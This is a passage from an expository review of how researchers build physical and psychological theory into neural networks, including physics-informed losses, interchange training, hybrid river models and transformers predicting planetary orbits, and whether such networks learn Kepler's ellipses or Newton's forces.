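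The first part compares the network's output with *N* measured concentrations. The second checks the law at *M* other times, which need no measurements. *λ* sets how much the law counts. Software can calculate the slope d*û*/d*t* exactly from the network's weights. If *k* is 0.3 and the network outputs a concentration of 2 with a slope of −0.5, the law requires a slope of −0.6. The discrepancy is 0.1, so that check adds 0.01 to the second sum.

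The network can still violate the law between the points where training checks it. If the only measurement is the starting concentration, a network could match it, then predict a concentration that drops to zero before the first check and stays there. Its loss would be zero, because a constant concentration of zero satisfies the law. *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (He and Yuan, 2026) cites a proof that infinitely many wrong functions can satisfy an equation at every point where training checks it.

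In practice, training often fails to find the right function even for simple equations. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, used the convection equation, which describes a pattern that moves at a constant speed *β* without changing shape:

∂*u*/∂*t* + *β*·∂*u*/∂*x* = 0

If the pattern starts as sin(*x*), the exact solution is sin(*x* − *βt*). They gave a network with four layers of 50 units the starting pattern and the equation. The network did well when the pattern moved slowly (small *β*) and failed when it moved faster. They then trained the same network in stages, beginning with a slow pattern and using the resulting weights to start training on a faster one.

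| Speed *β* | Error with ordinary training | Error with gradual training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 89.7% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 5.3% |

The network was therefore large enough to represent the solution, but the solution was hard to find. Adjusting *λ* did not help enough. A low *λ* made training easier, but the result no longer satisfied the equation. For another equation, which combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, Krishnapriyan and colleagues had the network solve short stretches of time in sequence instead of the whole period at once. In one case this cut the error from 93.5 to 2.4 per cent.

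Researchers disagree about why training fails. Krishnapriyan and colleagues thought that the penalty makes the loss so irregular that training gets stuck far from the solution. *PDE-aware Optimizer for Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) emphasises conflict between the parts of the loss. A change in the weights that improves one part can worsen another, so training may satisfy some constraints and neglect the rest. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, attribute the failures to rounding. Networks usually store numbers with about seven significant digits. The standard training program for these networks stops when the loss barely changes between steps, and with so few digits it can stop much too early.

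Xu and colleagues have good evidence that this happened in their runs. They took a network that had settled on a wrong solution to the convection equation, switched to arithmetic with about sixteen digits of precision and resumed training. The loss fell only slightly, but the error in the solution dropped steeply. A loss close to zero is therefore weak evidence that a network has solved the equation.

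He and Yuan compared extra precision with another remedy, a network designed for sequences and trained with a penalty when its predictions for overlapping stretches of time disagree. They set *β* to 50, trained from five random starts and counted an error below 5 per cent as a success. Extra precision raised the ordinary network's successes only from none to one. With the overlap penalty, the sequence network succeeded twice at ordinary precision and three times at extra precision, but it always failed without the penalty.

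They conclude that neither remedy is enough alone, but counting only the errors below the cut-off understates how much extra precision helped. The ordinary network's errors ranged from 80 to 101 per cent with ordinary precision. Extra precision reduced four of the five to between 4.5 and 8 per cent, though only one of those was below the cut-off. So far, theory offers limited help in choosing a remedy. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) analyses when training succeeds, but only for linear equations and networks with a single, very wide hidden layer.

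Even with better training, the penalty would constrain only the network's output. The loss uses the slope of that output over time, so two networks that give the same output at every time incur the same penalty, however differently they compute it. A network could therefore predict the drug's decline accurately without any internal quantity that represents the rate of loss. Researchers can also estimate *k* from the measurements during training, but although *k* has a physical meaning, it is part of the equation in the loss and need not correspond to anything in the network.

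### Pretraining on a theory's predictions

A theory that makes predictions can generate as much training data as a designer wants. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, used such data to predict how people choose between gambles. Most people, for instance, would turn down an even chance of winning or losing $100, although the bet is worth zero on average.

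Their theory was BEAST, a psychological model that combines an estimate of each gamble's average payoff with four tendencies:

- expecting the worst outcome
- treating all outcomes as equally likely
- paying attention to whether a payoff is a gain or a loss
- avoiding immediate regret

Bourgin and colleagues transferred BEAST's predictions to a network in three steps:

1. They generated about 100,000 pairs of gambles and used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each gamble.
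2. They trained a network to reproduce those predictions.
3. They fine-tuned the network on a small set of real human choices, changing the weights only slightly at each step.

They tested the pretrained network on data from a 2015 forecasting competition, which had 90 gambling problems, 30 of them for testing. An ordinary network trained only on the human data had a typical error of 27 percentage points when predicting what share of people would choose a gamble. BEAST by itself was off by 9.9 points, the best earlier combination of BEAST with machine learning by 8.4, and the pretrained network by 7.3.

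Thirty problems is a small test, and Bourgin and colleagues showed that BEAST's score varies considerably even between samples of 210 problems. They therefore collected 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems. With 1 per cent of the new training data, or about 100 problems, the typical error was 12.6 points with BEAST pretraining and 19.7 without. With all of the data, it was 9.7 points either way. This supports Dobnik and Kelleher's claim that theory helps when data are scarce. But because the network without BEAST pretraining eventually predicted equally well, the pretrained network's final accuracy is not evidence that BEAST is right about how people decide.

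Pretraining also doesn't give the network BEAST's parts. The network learned from BEAST's predictions without access to the steps that produced them, so nothing made it form a separate unit for regret or for expecting the worst. A theory with different tendencies but the same predictions would have produced the same training data. Bourgin and colleagues concede that their method gives up some of the original theory's interpretability for better predictions.

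### Training internal states directly

If a theory specifies intermediate steps, a designer can train on those steps as well as on the answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the swapping of internal states, which researchers use to test finished networks, into a training method called interchange intervention training. The designer writes the theory as a causal model, in effect a short program with named variables, and assigns each variable to a group of units. Training makes the same swap in the program and the network, and the loss measures how far their outputs differ:

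loss = Σ Loss(program's output after the swap, network's output after the swap)

The sum runs over pairs of inputs. Each pair has a base input, which the program and network process, and a source input, which supplies the state to insert.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate a training step with a tiny network that computes "and". It should output "true" only if both of its inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are 1. The program stores the first input in a variable *V*₁ and the second in *V*₂, then checks whether both are 1. The network has two units, *h*₁ for *V*₁ and *h*₂ for *V*₂:

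*h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

output = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1

A positive output means "true". The network is right on all four possible inputs, since only (1, 1) gives a positive result, 0.05. One step of training goes like this:

1. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source.
2. Run the program on the base, but take *V*₁ from the source. Both variables are now 1, so the program outputs "true".
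3. Run the network on the base, but take *h*₁ from its run on the source. Then *h*₁ is 0.45 and *h*₂ is 0.5, so the output is −0.05, which means "false".
4. Use backpropagation to raise that output. The weight from *x*₁ to *h*₁ goes from 0.45 to 0.5012 and the weight from *x*₂ to *h*₂ from 0.5 to 0.5512. The constant and the two output weights also rise a little.

The same swap now gives about 0.13, or "true". Before the step, the network's result differed from the program's on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, and afterwards it matched on all of them. Its answers without swaps stayed the same. The original network had reached the right answer for (1, 1) only because two weights of 0.05 carried a little of each input into the other input's unit, which tests of its answers could not have revealed. Without those weights, the total would have been 0.95, just short of the threshold.

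For a more realistic test, Geiger and colleagues used pictures of four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. If it is 5, for example, the answer is the bottom-left digit. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions in the training pictures, but did in the test pictures. They assigned a quarter of an early layer to each of the four digits in the picture.

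| Training method | Correct answers on new pictures | Correct results after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Extra pictures made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange training without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Interchange training did best, but simply making extra pictures came close. The successful version also moved states from one position to another, say from top right to bottom left, which taught the network to treat a digit alike wherever it appeared. More surprisingly, the last row shows that a network trained without these swaps still agreed with the program on 99.5 per cent of swaps in the training pictures, yet failed almost completely on the new pictures. A network can therefore follow a theory's steps closely on familiar inputs without following them on new ones.

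Their language experiment shows more clearly that a network can give the right answers without computing them as the program does. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Extra training sentences made its answers nearly perfect, but its internal states seldom had the effects the program predicted. With interchange training on a middle or later layer, it scored close to 100 per cent on both answers and internal effects. Interchange training helped less on a third task, following commands such as walking to a small red circle. Even when the researchers also trained the states to predict the program's variables, the network followed only 14.7 per cent of commands that required new directions, up from none with ordinary training.

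This method addresses a weakness of the module networks that Subramanian and colleagues studied, in which a counting module could ignore the objects that an earlier module had found. With interchange training, a counter that ignored those objects would raise the loss, because swapping them would not change the count as the theory predicts. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero, the program correctly describes the network's computation at the level of the program's variables. The program does not constrain the computation below that level. For example, their program for the digit pictures looks up each digit's value, so it does not constrain how the network recognises a 7.

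The designer also has to choose which units represent which variable, and a poor choice can make the method fail. In the digit task, assigning the variables to later layers did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to people with type 1 diabetes, also notes that different assignments can give different results.

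### Keeping the equations and learning the rest

A hybrid model computes its output with equations from theory and uses a network for the parts that theory leaves open. River forecasting is a good test of this approach, because hydrologists have long used simple equations for how rain becomes river flow. They treat a river basin as a set of stores, or buckets, that fill and drain. For one bucket the equations are

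d*S*/d*t* = *P* − *E* − *Q*

*Q* = *S*/*T*

where *S* is the water in store, *P* is rain, *E* is evaporation and *Q* is the flow out. The larger *T* is, the more slowly the bucket drains. If it holds 100 millimetres of water and *T* is 20 days, 5 millimetres flow out per day.

In *To bucket or not to bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) compared models of 669 river basins in Great Britain. One was a standard hydrological model, SHM, which has separate stores for snow, soil water, and fast, medium and slow flow. Their hybrid version adds an LSTM, a recurrent network that can retain information over long sequences. The LSTM takes the weather and facts about the basin as input and sets new values for all eight of SHM's parameters each day. SHM's equations then calculate the flow. They trained the LSTM only on measured river flow.

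To test whether the equations mattered, they replaced SHM with two worse models. One was a single bucket. The other, called NonSense, sent rain through the slow store first and the soil last, an order hydrologists would reject. They scored each model by its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average flow. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0.

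| Equations | Median score with fixed parameters | Median score with parameters from the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 |

The learned part clearly compensated for wrong physics. With parameters from the LSTM, NonSense predicted better than the ordinary SHM in 60 per cent of basins. This was possible partly because the researchers let *T* in the formula for one bucket vary between 1 and 500. With 100 millimetres in store, the network could produce any daily flow from 0.2 to 100 millimetres by choosing *T*. The equation still prevents the bucket from releasing water it does not hold, but it barely constrains when the water comes out. A good score therefore can't show which set of equations is right, and Acuña Espinoza and colleagues advise against using such hybrids to choose between theories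 on performance alone.

The one constraint that did hold, water balance, sometimes made the predictions worse. If records understate rainfall, a model that has to balance its water cannot make up the shortfall, whereas an LSTM can learn to correct for it. The SHM hybrid did worse than predicting the average in 44 basins, compared with 3 for the LSTM alone, and most of those 44 were also among the worst for ordinary SHM. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* tested this directly and found that enforcing the balance appears to reduce overall accuracy. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025) found that hybrids performed much like an LSTM during extreme events, where theory might be expected to help most.

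### Did the buckets keep their meaning?

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues initially found encouraging signs that they did. Although the SHM hybrid had not been trained on soil moisture, the water in its soil store had a median correlation of 0.86 with estimates from ERA5-Land, a dataset that reconstructs past conditions on land. Its correlation with the soil store in ordinary SHM was 0.96.

But the comparison with ERA5-Land hardly tests the physics. Ordinary SHM also scored 0.86, the single bucket 0.82 and NonSense 0.85. Rain and evaporation drive soil moisture in all these models, so even a store in the wrong place rises in wet weather and falls in dry weather. Other researchers had trained a probe to read soil moisture from an LSTM with no buckets, and it reached 0.90. The hybrid needed no soil data to produce an estimate, which is an advantage, though a simple probe needs very little.

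Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, examined how the LSTM in a hybrid model adjusts the parameters of the equations. They began with artificial river flows from a single store with a known outflow of *S*^1.2/24, where *S* is the amount of water stored. When the hybrid contained the correct formula, the LSTM kept the parameters almost constant and close to their true values. When the formula had an unnecessary parameter, the LSTM set it to about zero. When the researchers substituted the simpler rule *Q* = *S*/*T* for the outflow *Q*, the LSTM made *T* longer in dry spells and shorter in floods, and the hybrid still reproduced the flows almost perfectly, so the error in the equation was visible in the parameters but not in the predictions.

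In real rivers, the LSTM sometimes bypassed stores. In one basin, NonSense with an LSTM kept the level of its slow store almost flat and continually adjusted the capacity of its soil store to match the water in it, so that any new water ran straight through. The model's three stores, arranged in an absurd order, therefore behaved much like one store with a delay. The same happened to a store in the more sensible model. In that basin, the SHM hybrid predicted flows much like those of ordinary SHM but left its slow store unused, so reading that store's level as groundwater would have been misleading.

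Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also tried to measure how much the LSTM had to model, using the entropy of its internal states, which is higher when the states vary more widely. If the equations in a hybrid reduce what the LSTM has to model, the LSTM should have lower entropy there than on its own. However, the LSTM on its own had the lowest entropy of all the models in 91 per cent of 671 basins, and the SHM hybrid had the lowest in only eight.

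Those figures suggest that the equations usually made the task harder, but entropy is an imperfect guide. NonSense had the lowest median entropy of the three hybrids, apparently because its chain of stores was easy to reshape. The models also differed in accuracy, which makes their entropies harder to compare. The records of which parameters changed and which stores emptied or stayed constant are better evidence of what happened to the theory.

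Limiting what the network can change would protect the equations, but it can reduce accuracy. When Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let the LSTM vary just one of SHM's eight parameters, the model was only slightly more accurate than ordinary SHM and much less accurate than the full hybrid. The LSTM's entropy also rose, because its corrections to the whole model had to go through a single parameter.

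### What happens when the theory is wrong?

The four methods differ in what they constrain, and so in what a wrong theory does to the network:

| Method | What the theory constrains | Likely result if the theory is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for breaking a law | Outputs, approximately | A compromise between the law and the data |
| Pretraining on simulated data | Outputs, mainly while real data are scarce | Real data gradually override the theory |
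| Interchange training | The effects of chosen internal states | The network learns the wrong steps |
| Equations with learned parameters | The final calculation, if the parameters have little freedom | The parameters compensate |

Only interchange training and built-in equations can make a network more mechanistic in content, because only they build the theory's variables into its computation. Interchange training does this more directly, but it assumes that the program's answers are correct. A network that perfectly matched a wrong program would be easy to explain but would still misrepresent the world. Researchers therefore need to compare the network's predictions with real data as well as its internal states with the program.

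The compensation in hybrid models makes it harder to read the stores as real quantities, but it can also help to correct the theory. Suppose the enzyme that breaks down the drug becomes saturated, so that the true rate of loss is 0.25*u*/(0.5 + *u*), the Michaelis–Menten form. A designer who assumes simple decay builds the equation d*u*/d*t* = −*ku* into a hybrid and lets a network choose *k* at each moment. To fit the data, the network has to set *k* to 0.25/(0.5 + *u*), which is 0.1 when the concentration is 2 and 0.25 when it has fallen to 0.5. The predictions would be right, but the changing *k* would be a clear sign that the equation is wrong, and a plot of *k* against *u* would show the correct formula.

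But a single dose would not be enough for that. The concentration falls steadily after one dose, so *k* would rise both with time and with falling concentration, and the network could have learned either relationship. Giving different doses would separate the two relationships, because the same concentration would then occur at different times.

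## Does a network that predicts orbits learn Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces?

Whether a network learns ellipses or forces has depended on how much theory its designer supplied. A large transformer that started with almost none predicted planets' positions nearly perfectly, but failed when researchers tested whether it had learned about force. That failure is disputed, because fine-tuning the model for the test may have destroyed what it had learned. Smaller transformers developed activations that tracked ellipses when they had a long memory, and force when they could remember only two positions. Researchers extracted the law of gravitation from a network with two of Newton's laws built into its architecture.

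### Two routes to the same position

A planet orbiting a single star is a good test case because Kepler's laws and Newton's law predict the same positions by different calculations. Suppose the planet moves in a circle of radius 1, in units where *GM* = 1, and an astronomer records its position every 0.2 units of time. The star is at (0, 0), and the planet's last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0).

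A Newtonian prediction starts from where the planet would go if nothing pulled on it, which is another step just like the last one, and then adds the star's pull. If *r*(*t*) is the planet's position at step *t* and |*r*(*t*)| is its distance from the star, the rule is

*r*(*t* + 1) = 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − 1) − 0.04 · *r*(*t*)/|*r*(*t*)|³

where 0.04 is the square of the time step. Another step like the last would take the planet to (1.020, 0.199). The pull brings it back by 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is right to three decimal places. Two positions suffice here because *GM* is known. If the star's mass could vary, the predictor would need at least one more position, to see how sharply the path had already been bending.

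A Keplerian prediction needs no force. Every ellipse with the star at one focus satisfies

|*r*| = *p* − *e*₁*x* − *e*₂*y*

where *p*, *e*₁ and *e*₂ set its size, shape and direction. Each past position supplies one equation, so three positions determine the ellipse. The position before the other two was (0.921, −0.389). All three are at distance 1 from the star, which makes *p* equal to 1 and the other two numbers 0, so the orbit is a circle. Kepler's rule for speed is that the line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. It swept an area of 0.1 in the last step, and sweeping another 0.1 takes the planet to (0.980, 0.199).

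Both calculations arrive at the same point, so a network's accuracy on ordinary orbits can't reveal which of them it resembles.

### A transformer with almost no theory

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and represented each system as a sequence of positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that a transformer could predict the next position much as a language model predicts the next word. The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). Its squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

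To find out whether the transformer had also learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues devised a test called an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read anything from the activations. It relies on the fact that a small dataset leaves many answers open, so the way a network fills the gaps reveals which similarities between inputs it relies on. For orbits, the test works like this:

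1. Take the quantities that determine a planet's motion in Newton's theory, namely the masses and the relative positions and velocities, and combine them into one number by a random weighted sum.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer to output that number, using only 100 examples.
3. Do this 100 times with different weighted sums, and run every copy on the same new orbits.
4. For each pair of inputs, measure how far apart the copies' outputs are, and compare the result with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the Newtonian quantities directly.

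The copies of the transformer often gave similar outputs for planets in very different Newtonian states, and different outputs for planets in similar states. If the transformer organised orbits by Newtonian state, each copy would give nearly the same output for two planets in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues then tested force itself. They fine-tuned the transformer on the eight planets of our own solar system, supplying the true force at 1 per cent of the positions, and its estimates at the other positions were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and looked for a formula behind its predictions. For this they used symbolic regression, in which software tries out large numbers of formulas built from given variables and operations and keeps those that fit well without being too long. The variables were the distance *r*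 and the two masses, *m*₁ and *m*₂. Instead of Newton's *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², five samples of the transformer's predictions gave these formulas:

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five don't include the distance. The software recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions on all five samples, so it was not the source of the error.

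Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports. The five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so its prediction for a point could not depend on which sample the point was in. More likely, no short formula fits the network's predictions well, and the search returns a different poor fit each time.

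The comparison with the oracle is also not quite fair, because the oracle received the planets' masses, while the transformer had seen only positions. The force it had to predict depends on a planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit, since a planet that is twice as heavy feels twice the force and needs twice the force to change course. The transformer therefore could not have learned the masses from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two moments from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which may let the network infer the constant that scales the force for that orbit.

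Their better answer is a second experiment, in which they trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies then move noticeably, and their masses can be inferred from their positions. Symbolic regression on this network's predictions gave *m*₁/e^*r*. This formula is still wrong, but the force it describes at least weakens with distance.

A network can predict well without tracking the parts of a theory that make no difference to the prediction. Vafa and colleagues found an example in networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Two different boards can allow the same legal moves, and the networks were more likely to treat such boards as alike. They fine-tuned a transformer to assign random labels to boards and scored how well it told different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. It scored 0.625 when the legal moves differed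 and 0.458 when they were the same. Similarly, a planet's mass affects the force on it but has little effect on where it goes next.

The language models of mid-2025 had the same problem, even though they had been trained on text about Newton. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and the strength of the force at ten of 450 moments, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor. All three models are now well behind the best, so this result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

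### A shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to three things the transformer lacked: a smooth representation of space, resistance to its own errors, and a bias toward the recent past.

The lack of smoothness comes from the bins. At the start of training, the network represents each bin by a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to try to read each bin's coordinate from its list in the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released. The R² was only about 0.86. They call this a "deal breaker", because a network without the planet's position can't calculate its distance from the star. That is too strong, since the network predicted positions extremely well and must have recovered the coordinates somewhere. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge,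 the coordinates could be stored in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

The bins cause a more basic difficulty for anything like Newton's calculation. Vafa and colleagues divided 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun) into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 units wide. Half of their sequences recorded positions once a week. In a week, the Sun's pull shifts the Earth about one bin from where it would otherwise have gone. Rounding the two previous positions to the nearest bin can throw off the prediction by up to one and a half bins, which is more than the effect of gravity. For Saturn, the weekly effect of gravity is about a hundredth of a bin. A network on this grid therefore can't use Newton's method to predict the next position from two positions a week apart. It has to combine many positions, as someone fitting a curve would. The other half of the sequences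 had gaps of six months, in which the Earth goes halfway round the Sun.

Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with the coordinates themselves. Small errors then built up when the network predicted many steps in a row from its own output, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted better than the ones with bins at every dataset size tested.

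They then varied the network's memory, the number of past positions it could use. Their simulated orbits were simpler than Vafa and colleagues' and used the same units as the example above, with *GM* equal to 1 and a time step of 0.2. They trained linear probes to read either the parameters of the ellipse or the force from the network's activations:

| Positions in memory | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
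|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues call the long-memory network Keplerian and the short-memory network Newtonian. As the memory grew between those two lengths, the force became steadily harder to read from the network and the ellipse became easier to read.

The Keplerian network predicted better, especially many steps ahead. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its resistance to noise, which makes sense because, in Newton's rule, an error in the latest position counts double in the next one, while an ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out their errors. An engineer who wanted the most accurate forecasts would therefore choose the network that is less like Newton's theory, so more accurate predictions are not a sign that a network has found the force behind the orbits.

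Liu and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that a Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations. This is plausible for some situations, such as a collision that suddenly changes a planet's velocity. Two steps later, the short-memory network would have only positions from the new orbit, while 98 of the 100 positions in the other network's memory would still be from the old one. But if the star lost half its mass, the short-memory network would probably fail too, because it was trained only on stars with *GM* equal to 1, and two positions are not enough to infer a different value.

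The probes found a less clear division than the names "Keplerian" and "Newtonian" imply. With an R² of 0.9, each network still carried a good deal of information about the quantity the other represented best. The force can be read from the short-memory network, but that doesn't show that the network follows Newton's rule step by step. Some orbits in the data bring the planet within 0.1 of the star, where the pull is 100 and the last term of the rule is 100 × 0.04 = 4, four times the length of the entire orbit. A network that used only this rule would predict that the planet leaves its solar system, so a good prediction there requires some other calculation.

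### Building in Newton's laws of motion

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, supplied much more theory and got much more out. They used a graph network, which represents a system as a set of objects and the connections between them. Here the objects were 31 bodies, namely the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, and every pair of bodies had a connection, which makes 465 pairs. The network calculates how each body accelerates in four steps:

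1. For each pair, a small neural network takes the displacement between the two bodies and one learned number for each body, and outputs a vector.
2. The graph network applies this vector to one of the bodies and its exact opposite to the other, as Newton's third law requires.
3. It adds up all the vectors that act on each body.
4. It divides the total by the body's learned number to get the acceleration, as in Newton's second law.

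The layout gives the vectors the role of forces and the learned numbers the role of masses. It does not specify how force depends on distance or mass, and Lemos and colleagues supplied only the Sun's mass, which they set to 1 as the unit. They trained the network to match the bodies' accelerations, using 30 years of positions and velocities from NASA's tables at half-hour intervals, and kept another three years for validation. NASA calculates its tables with gravitational models fitted to observations, so the data were cleaner than raw telescope records.

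The trained network's error in acceleration was about 0.2 per cent on the validation data, but the orbits it predicted drifted away from the true ones after several months. Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression to the small network from step 1, using 500 examples of its inputs and outputs. The software tried more than a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

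*F* = −*G* · *M*₁*M*₂*r*/|*r*|³

This is Newton's law of gravitation, with *r* as the displacement between the bodies. Replacing the small network with this formula and refitting the masses reduced the average error in the masses from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The predicted orbits also became much more accurate, about as good as those from Newton's law with the true masses.

The formula outperformed the network it came from, which is strong evidence that the search had found the right law rather than a convenient summary. The network had learned an approximation to the law, with errors that the simple formula left out. The replacement is also a test of recomposition, like rewriting the curve-detecting circuit by hand.

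Lemos and colleagues found larger errors in the masses the network learned for Mercury, Venus and several small moons. A planet's orbit doesn't reveal its own mass, so the network can learn a body's mass only from its pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons to pull on, and a better network couldn't recover information about their masses that the data don't contain.

*Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (Cranmer, Xu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study with simulated bodies, explains why the vectors in such a network should turn into forces. In that study, a second learned network converted the sum of the small network's outputs into a change in velocity. If the conversion works for any number of neighbours, including one, then converting the sum must give the same result as converting each output separately and adding the results. Only linear conversions do that,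 so the outputs must be the true forces, apart from some fixed rotation or stretching.

That argument holds only if the output contains as many numbers as a force does, which is two on a plane and three in space. If the output is larger, the small network can pass on other information about its bodies, and the second network can compute the forces instead. Cranmer and colleagues found signs of this in simulations with a 1/*r*² force. Networks with larger outputs predicted well for the number of bodies they had trained on, but their errors grew sharply when the researchers added more bodies. Networks with outputs of two or three numbers predicted more accurately in that test. Limiting the output kept the module to its assigned task, much as hiding the surrounding words did in the networks that Subramanian and colleagues studied.

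Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their result depended on what they built in. Besides including Newton's second and third laws, they ensured that moving the whole system would not change its forces, trained on randomly rotated copies of the data, and chose units that made the very wide range of distances manageable. The network arguably had most of Newton's theory before training, but nothing in its layout favoured an inverse-square law. Cranmer and colleagues used a similar layout to recover a 1/*r* law from a simulation with a 1/*r* force, so the form of the law came from the data.

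### Did the test destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that Vafa and colleagues' transformer may have encoded force all along. An inductive bias probe changes the network's weights before measuring anything, so a poor result could reflect damage from the fine-tuning. They trained a transformer of the same size on orbits and froze it. They then compared several ways of predicting the force in 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range:

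| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen activations | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The linear probe worked best on activations near the tenth of the transformer's twelve blocks. Fine-tuning changed the deeper blocks most. Afterwards, their activations tracked the planet's speed and its distance from the star less closely, but tracked mass just as closely. Internò and colleagues think this happened because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. With so little variety, a network can reduce its loss through shortcuts and discard information it would need for other data.

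Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. In a simulation of an exploding star, Internò and colleagues' networks predicted the next state badly, and linear probes of their activations recovered almost nothing about the energy. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the correlation with the true energy from about 0.2 to 0.71, presumably because the network learned about energy during fine-tuning. A score after fine-tuning, good or bad, therefore doesn't show whether the network had learned this beforehand.

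This is a serious objection to one reading of the original result, but it doesn't apply to all the evidence. The complaint about identical stars applies to the test on our own solar system, which has only one star. For the symbolic regression, however, Vafa and colleagues describe fine-tuning the network on 9,000 systems with stars between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of the Sun, and it still failed.

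The law that Internò and colleagues recovered from the frozen network is also far from Newton's. Their best formula is 0.1/*r*² plus a sine term that they treat as noise. At distance 10, the first term is only 0.001, while a sine can be as large as 1. The first term contains neither mass, and the star's mass appears only in the sine term. In one of the two simpler formulas they list, 1/(1/*r* + 1.16), the force grows with distance. The probe also did badly on Venus, where the correlation fell to about 0.4, and its estimates for Uranus were off by about 70 per cent. The activations contained a good deal of information about the force, but the evidence that they contained an inverse-square law is weak.

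The two groups are partly answering different questions. Internò and colleagues ask what information the network holds after its original training, while Vafa and colleagues ask what the network applies to a new task. People commonly adapt large networks to new tasks by fine-tuning them, so if a little fine-tuning wipes out the network's information about distance, in practice the network does not apply that information to new problems. There is some evidence that this matters, since the Othello networks that did better on the inductive bias probe also tended to learn new tasks about the board more accurately. A fairer version of the orbit test would use varied stars and protect the original weights, perhaps by training only a small set of added ones.

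The dispute affects the conclusions others can draw from the result. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) call Vafa and colleagues' result on orbits the "starkest example" of a gap between prediction and explanation. They infer that the main obstacle to scientific discovery with networks is that networks often fail to form genuine mechanisms, rather than being hard to interpret, and that designers must therefore encourage mechanisms during training. The evidence from the frozen activations makes orbits a weaker example of that failure. It does not affect Posner and colleagues' other point, that interpreting a network explains the network and not the world, since Internò and colleagues knew from Newton's work to look for force.

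### Is a readable force a used force?

Even if a probe could read force perfectly from the network's activations, that would not show that the network uses force to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues cited this limit of ordinary probes as a reason to prefer their own test. Force is especially easy to find by accident, because for a given star it depends only on the planet's position. If a network represents position in a convenient form, a probe might be able to read force from it even if the network never calculates force.

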